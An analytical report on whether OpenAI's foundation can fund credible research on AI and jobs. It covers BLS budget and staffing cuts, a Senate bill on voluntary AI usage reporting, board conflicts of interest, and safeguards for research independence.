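The budget of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) rose slightly between fiscal 2025 and 2026, from $704.0 million to $708.5 million, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Over the same period, its workforce fell by 12%, from the equivalent of 2,019 full-time employees to 1,773, largely because of a government hiring freeze and an offer of paid resignation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that more than a third of senior career posts were vacant, with the gaps concentrated in the teams that produce employment estimates. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026), statistical experts said that replacing the lost expertise would take time.

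Inflation also reduced the budget's purchasing power by 14.2% between 2009 and 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's *Bureau of Labor Statistics* assessment.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $668.0 million for the BLS, a cut of $40.5 million, and proposed merging the agency with two other statistical agencies at the Department of Commerce. Congress may not agree, since it gave the BLS about $60 million more than the administration requested for 2026. The Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a group of people and organizations that use BLS data, asked for at least $754 million.

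Some of the losses affect research on AI and jobs. The BLS did not collect the household survey for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so that month's data are permanently missing. It has stopped its monthly publication of state figures on job openings, hires and layoffs and now plans to publish them once a year. To free staff for other work, it also lowered its target from 83,700 to 30,000 data series on jobs gained and lost as businesses open, grow, shrink and close.

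The 2027 request would also suspend a new survey following young people from school into work, saving $14.5 million. The youngest group in the agency's existing surveys of this kind was aged 12 to 16 at the end of 1996 and is now in its forties. Without a new group, researchers cannot use these surveys to study how AI changes the start of a career, where the ADP payroll data suggest the effect is largest.

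The main household survey, the CPS, has become less precise. Its sample of 60,000 households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. Response rates have fallen from just over 90% to the upper 60s in 15 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) told Congress that fewer than 50 changed responses could now move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Figures for small groups are even less reliable.

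The agency wants to let people answer online, but they may respond differently to a screen than to an interviewer. If the new format led more people to report that they were looking for work, unemployment would appear to rise even if nothing had changed. To detect such effects, the BLS and the Census Bureau propose running a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months. They estimate the whole modernization plan would cost about $60 million a year. They also see an opportunity to measure AI's effects on work with the survey, but only as part of a larger redesign later.

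### How much capacity could the pledge build?

These budgets give a rough idea of what the Foundation could afford. It hasn't disclosed its research budget, so the table shows both the full pledge and a hypothetical $50 million for measurement.

| Public program | Cost per year | $250 million would last | $50 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole BLS | $708.5 million | 4 months | 26 days |
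| All BLS labor force statistics | $320 million | 9 months | 2 months |
| Modernizing the CPS | $60 million | 4 years | 10 months |
| A new survey of training by employers | $15 million | 17 years | 3 years |
| The suspended youth survey | $14.5 million | 17 years | 3 years |

The last two costs are uncertain. The BLS based its estimate for the training survey on designs from 2018 and warned that the actual cost might differ. The $14.5 million for the youth survey is one year's saving from a project still in development, and interviewing thousands of people for decades could cost more per year.

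The Foundation could not build a second BLS, but it could start one or two useful national surveys. A survey asking employers whether they use AI, for which tasks, and how their hiring has changed might cost about as much as the training survey, since both involve questioning a large sample of firms. $50 million could fund such a survey for about three years.

Three years may not be enough, because much of the value of employment statistics comes from asking the same questions for a long time, so that researchers can compare a new technology's effects with those of earlier recessions and recoveries. To fund a $15 million-a-year survey permanently from investment returns of 4% a year, the Foundation would have to set aside $375 million, more than the entire pledge. Otherwise it would need to renew the grant or persuade a government to take over.

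The money could therefore do more by improving existing systems. The Foundation could pay researchers to test survey questions about AI, check whether people understand them, and give the best ones to statistical offices. It could also help a state add occupations to the earnings records it collects from employers. Both improvements would outlast the grant if the agencies have enough staff to use them. Money for surveys probably also buys more in countries with lower wages, because collecting answers is the most expensive part of the CPS.

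### What private money cannot do without law

The BLS's most complete employment figures depend on legal powers that no foundation has. Employers covered by unemployment insurance laws must report their workers and wages to the states. From these reports, the BLS counts about 95% of jobs outside farming, at an estimated 12 million workplaces. It also uses the reports to choose which firms to survey and to correct the survey results. Private researchers running their own survey would have to ask a government for access to the reports or use a commercial list, which may omit new or small businesses.

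Many Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, including the Current Population Survey, are voluntary. But voluntary participation is a particular problem for a private researcher asking about AI and layoffs, because the firms with the most embarrassing answers have the most reason to refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have cut jobs because of AI. If 30% of those firms respond and 80% of the others do, the researcher hears from 6 firms that cut jobs and 64 that didn't, and estimates that about 9% of firms cut jobs instead of 20%. Surveying 10,000 firms would produce the same error. Higher payments might persuade more firms to respond, but only a law could require them all to.

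### The Senate bill on voluntary reporting

Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 30 April 2026. The bill would let AI developers and their large customers voluntarily send the Department of Labor combined figures showing which kinds of tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and age group, and how this changes over time. The BLS would run the system with help from the Census Bureau and publish the results in a database.

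OpenAI the company supports the bill, as do Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote the ADP study with two coauthors. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, quotes OpenAI's Chan Park as saying the bill would "improve the public data system". Park's statement contains no promise to submit data. Supporting the bill commits the companies to little, because they could decline to take part and federal agencies could not hold that against them.

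Combining several companies' figures would give a fuller picture than ChatGPT or Claude data alone. Each participant's first submission would cover the previous two years, which would help researchers distinguish real growth in AI use from increases caused by a new company joining the database. Like other usage data, though, the figures would not cover employment or pay. The bill prohibits participants from submitting performance data on individual employers, so researchers could not use the database to link a firm's AI use to its payroll.

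The bill's most useful provision for research on jobs may be a working group, led by the BLS, on publishing better data that combine workers' ages and occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say researchers need similar data to check their results for young workers. But the bill includes no money for the group or the database, and it would give both tasks to an agency that has just lost an eighth of its staff.

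Warner has also proposed mandatory reporting, with the Republican senator Josh Hawley. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025), their bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring and retraining connected to AI, and the Department of Labor to publish the figures every quarter. This would address jobs directly and prevent firms from staying silent. Employers would still have to judge what counts as an AI layoff. A company that installs a chatbot in the same month it loses a major client could plausibly blame either one for layoffs.

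The voluntary bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Warner and Budd introduced it, and it does not appear to have advanced since. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

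## Can research paid for by OpenAI's controlling foundation be independent?

Economists could do independent work with the Foundation's money if their contracts protected them, but the Foundation has not published any terms that do this. It has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Studies of other funders suggest that such interests can influence findings even when the research looks sound.

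### The Foundation's interest in the findings

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says this structure "directly links" the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. If the company's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion on those shares alone, more than five times the economic pledge. The Foundation also holds a warrant that pays out only after a very large rise in the share price, which adds to its incentive to see OpenAI's value grow.

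Research on jobs could affect that value through regulation, taxes and sales. Suppose a grantee shows that firms hire far fewer beginners after adopting AI, and governments respond with a tax on AI revenue. OpenAI would keep less of its revenue, and its shares would probably be worth less. The company already tries to influence policy in this area, since its June agenda includes workforce and economic transition (OpenAI, 2026).

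But the same study might help OpenAI sell its products, because an employer who wants to cut costs may see job losses as evidence that AI works. Research that plays down job losses therefore may not always benefit the Foundation. The most convenient finding for OpenAI might be that AI is very productive and that its harm to workers is easy to fix.

The pledge also covers research on ideas that could cost OpenAI money, such as the windfall taxes that Siddarth and Zaremba want to study. A foundation that cared only about the value of its OpenAI shares would have little reason to suggest these. Still, the foundation will choose who studies them, and a government that relies on the results will want to know how it chose the researchers.

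### Who sits on both boards

The nine shared directors are Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez and Vince in July 2026.

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only members of the Foundation's board who do not also sit on the company's board. They can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Christiano, whose appointment the Foundation announced in September, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. Both are AI researchers, so neither brings expertise in labor economics to decisions about this program.

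Some of the shared directors also have business interests in how employers use AI. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the financial company BNY. Both are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Taylor runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service and, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, is an OpenAI partner. Young Americans are finding less work in customer support, among other occupations, so a study of job losses in call centers could affect Sierra as well as OpenAI.

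Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, but *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. There is no public evidence that any director has interfered with a research grant, though the Foundation has not announced any economic research grants.

### What the attorneys general required

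The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to about 20 conditions. Neither state's conditions mention research grants, but several affect the people who control those grants.

Under the strictest condition, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues and ignore shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as safety and security. Job losses probably fall outside the rule, so the directors could consider the effect on shareholders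 if they had to decide whether to release data that made AI's effect on employment look bad.

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's directors have a broader duty to support the mission in everything they do, including grantmaking. But nine of them also have duties to the company. If a grantee told the Foundation that it would publish a damaging study in the week that OpenAI sells shares to the public, a shared director who heard about it would have a duty to protect the research and, as a director of the company, a strong reason to want it delayed.

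California requires directors who serve on both the foundation's and the company's boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training. OpenAI must also have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a director with a stake in a study's results would have to stay out of decisions about that study.

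Delaware and California both wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. Christiano's appointment met Delaware's version about six weeks before the deadline. California's memorandum specified a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfies it.

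The Foundation's power over the company's board is also limited, because other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation still held the 26% of shares it had at the restructuring and opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would be needed. That would be hard to organize, but a shared director cannot ignore investors completely.

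### Critics' objections and OpenAI's replies

Most published criticism concerns the Foundation's structure rather than its plans for economic research. The coalition Not For Private Gain lists jobs and economic impact among the grantmaking areas that fit OpenAI's mission. But it thinks the Foundation is moving too slowly, because the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year is less than 1% of its stake, which the coalition values at roughly $200 billion.

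The coalition also worries that the Foundation could pay for things the company would otherwise buy itself. When RAISE US began, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. The coalition argues that the nonprofit should not become "an ordinary PR or government affairs arm". The same test is reasonable for research grants, and the company should pay for any study that mainly helps it argue for its preferred policies.

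*OpenAI Report Card* calls the shared boards a "structural conflict of interest" and considers it unrealistic to expect them to put the mission ahead of profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) similarly argues that leading AI companies in general resolve tensions between mission and money in favor of money, whatever their legal form. Lévesque's argument is about how companies behave, so it is a reason to be careful with the Foundation but does not show that its grants would bias anyone's results.

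OpenAI says that sharing directors between the foundation and the company avoids "fragmented governance" and ensures that its mission and commercial success advance together. That may be a good reason for a charity to share directors with a company it controls, but it does not help an economist whose findings would advance the mission at the expense of commercial success.

Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation a better reply. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. It also emphasizes that it is a separate nonprofit running its own charitable work. Siddarth and Zaremba promise "independent measurement" and say they want to strengthen an independent ecosystem of organizations, but they do not discuss the conflict of interest or how they would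 manage it.

Some of the staff also have close ties to the company. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, and Taylor announced in March that Anna Makanju, formerly the company's vice president of global impact, would run another Foundation program. Others, including Siddarth and the head of life sciences, came from elsewhere. Staff who came from OpenAI may not mean to protect it, but they are likely to share some of its assumptions about which questions matter.

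### Departures from OpenAI's economic research team

The most specific complaints about OpenAI and economic research concern the company's in-house team. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member had left in the months before.

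An economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work favorable to its own technology, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, had earlier said that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but, as the leading developer of AI, was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports that Kwon wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

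These accounts deserve some weight, but eWeek and Landymore both rely on a single WIRED investigation, much of which came from unnamed sources. Neither identifies a particular study that OpenAI blocked. Cunningham's staff page at METR, the AI evaluator where he now works, confirms only that he was on the team and co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI has also published uncomfortable figures since then, including Richmond's estimate that 18% of American jobs are at higher risk of automation.

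Kwon's reply supports part of the complaint. A company that feels responsible for the consequences of a finding has a reason to hold the finding back until it can offer a remedy, even if nobody intends to deceive the public. The complaints predate the Foundation's economic program and concern employees, whom the company can overrule much more easily than it could a university economist with a Foundation grant.

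### Do funders influence findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would.

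Poor methods did not seem to explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Sponsors can also get favorable results by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or by not publishing disappointing trials.

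A drug company usually pays for trials of its own product, may design them, and clearly wants a particular result. OpenAI's Exchange is similar in some ways, because the company pays for research on its own products and supplies the data. The Foundation's grants would resemble drug trials less, especially if a grantee used payroll or tax records that OpenAI did not control. It is also less obvious which finding about employment would suit OpenAI best. The 34% figure therefore cannot be applied to Foundation grants, but the medical evidence shows that checking a study's methods is not enough to rule out a sponsor's influence.

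Economics offers a closer comparison. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues collected 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy, and compared those by central-bank researchers with those by academics. The central-bank papers found larger effects on output and inflation and used more positive language in their abstracts. Almost all of them found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with about half of the academic papers.

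Fabo and colleagues also found that central-bank researchers who reported larger effects on output tended to have better careers later, and that managers were often heavily involved in research. These patterns suggest how an employer could influence findings without giving orders, but they do not prove that it happened. Central bankers may know more about the policy, and academics may gain from contradicting official views. The economists Weale and Wieladek later showed that some of the differences lost statistical significance when they gave less weight to extreme estimates. Fabo and colleagues replied that many of those estimates came from influential papers and deserved their full weight.

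This comparison applies best to economists on the payroll of OpenAI or the Econ Lab, whose managers can affect their work and their promotion. A professor with a single grant has more freedom because the university pays most of their salary. But a professor may still hesitate to upset the funder if they hope for a second grant or run an institute that would have to lay people off without one.

### Five safeguards

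The table lists five ways research institutions can limit a funder's influence. The Foundation has not promised any of them for its economic research, although it could still include them in individual contracts.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | The Foundation's research strand | The company's Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside selection panel | Funding only researchers likely to give convenient answers | Not promised | OpenAI sets the criteria; no outside panel mentioned |
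| Publication without approval | Burying or delaying unwelcome results | Not promised | Publication goes through OpenAI's review |
| Registered study plan | Changing the analysis after seeing the results | Not promised | "Design lock" suggested; no public registration required |
| Open data and code | Errors that outsiders cannot find | Not promised | Data under a nondisclosure agreement; no rule on sharing code |
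| Pooled funding | Dependence on one funder | Not promised | OpenAI pays |

Outside panels matter because a funder can produce lopsided evidence without altering any results. Suppose ten honest teams apply for grants. Five use methods that tend to detect job losses, and the rest use methods that tend to miss them. If the funder picks only the second group, each study may be competent, but together they will mislead. None of the other four safeguards would prevent this.

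The head of the OpenAI Foundation's Econ Lab would choose the projects, so directors who also serve the company might have little say in individual grants. But the head would still work for an organization those directors run. A panel of outside economists with published rules on conflicts of interest would give applicants more protection, as long as the Foundation could not replace members whose choices it disliked. The Foundation's advertisement for the head of the lab does not mention such a panel.

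A right to publish without the funder's approval protects the results once a study exists. Suppose ten studies estimate that AI has reduced junior hiring by 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%. The average is 5.5%. If the funder blocks the three highest estimates, the published average falls to 4%, even though every published figure is honest. A funder has legitimate reasons to read a draft, such as checking that it does not identify anyone. The contract could allow 30 days for comments and corrections, after which the researcher is free to publish.

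Researchers in the Exchange do not have this freedom, because OpenAI must review their publications. OpenAI also requires proposals to list which analyses are out of scope, so a researcher studying productivity who noticed signs of layoffs might need new permission to investigate them. OpenAI expects the program to produce "credible, independent evidence", which is hard to reconcile with this much control. The signed contracts may give researchers stronger rights, though.

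A registered plan is a public, dated description of the data, outcomes and calculations that a researcher files before seeing the results. The study of young workers in ADP's payroll data shows why this could help, since adjusting for education halved the employment gap. Economists could defend either calculation, so someone worried about a funder's reaction might choose the one the funder would prefer. If the plan specifies the calculation, readers can see whether the researcher later switched. Registration works less well with old data, which the researcher may already have explored. For a simulation, the plan should name the language model, the prompts and the number of runs, since changing the model can greatly alter the results.

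Open data and code let other economists repeat the work and try different assumptions. Researchers can't post people's pay records online, but they can publish their code and help others apply for access to the same records. Simulations raise fewer privacy problems, so a grantee could release every prompt and run, including those with awkward results.

Pooled funding keeps an institute from depending on one donor. If ten funders each pay a tenth of its budget, it can manage the loss of one. The Health Effects Institute in Boston began in 1980 with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, so that research on air pollution would not depend on the regulator or the industry alone. A pool containing only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would offer less protection, because all three would lose from a heavy tax on AI. The Foundation already shares costs with other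 funders in RAISE US and its city program.

### The cost of refusing the money

Refusing OpenAI's money would also have drawbacks. AI companies hold detailed records of how people use their products, which no statistical agency has. If outside economists refuse to work with these companies, only the companies' own staff, who are even less independent, will study the records. The Foundation is offering more money for this subject than almost any other private funder, at a time when the BLS is losing staff.

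Journalists who cover OpenAI face much the same choice about its money as economists who study its effects on workers. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimates that American newsrooms have received $25 million in cash through OpenAI's fund and two journalism organizations. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes a general rule against accepting corporate gifts, partly because nearly all large donations come from business success of some kind. But Tofel urges newsrooms to be cautious with a donor they cover.

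The case for accepting money is stronger than the case for accepting data with conditions. An economist with a Foundation grant could study tax or payroll records without giving OpenAI any control over the findings. AI companies can also provide data without requiring a publication review. The ADP study used figures on Claude that Anthropic publishes, and its authors didn't need Anthropic's permission to report their findings.

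The Foundation may be able to get outside researchers better access to OpenAI's data. California's memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum mentions research, products and tools but not usage data, and any arrangement would have to protect users' privacy and the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. Still, the Foundation could ask for regular, anonymous figures on ChatGPT use by occupation and industry, and publish them. Nine of the Foundation directors who would decide whether to insist on this also sit on the company's board.
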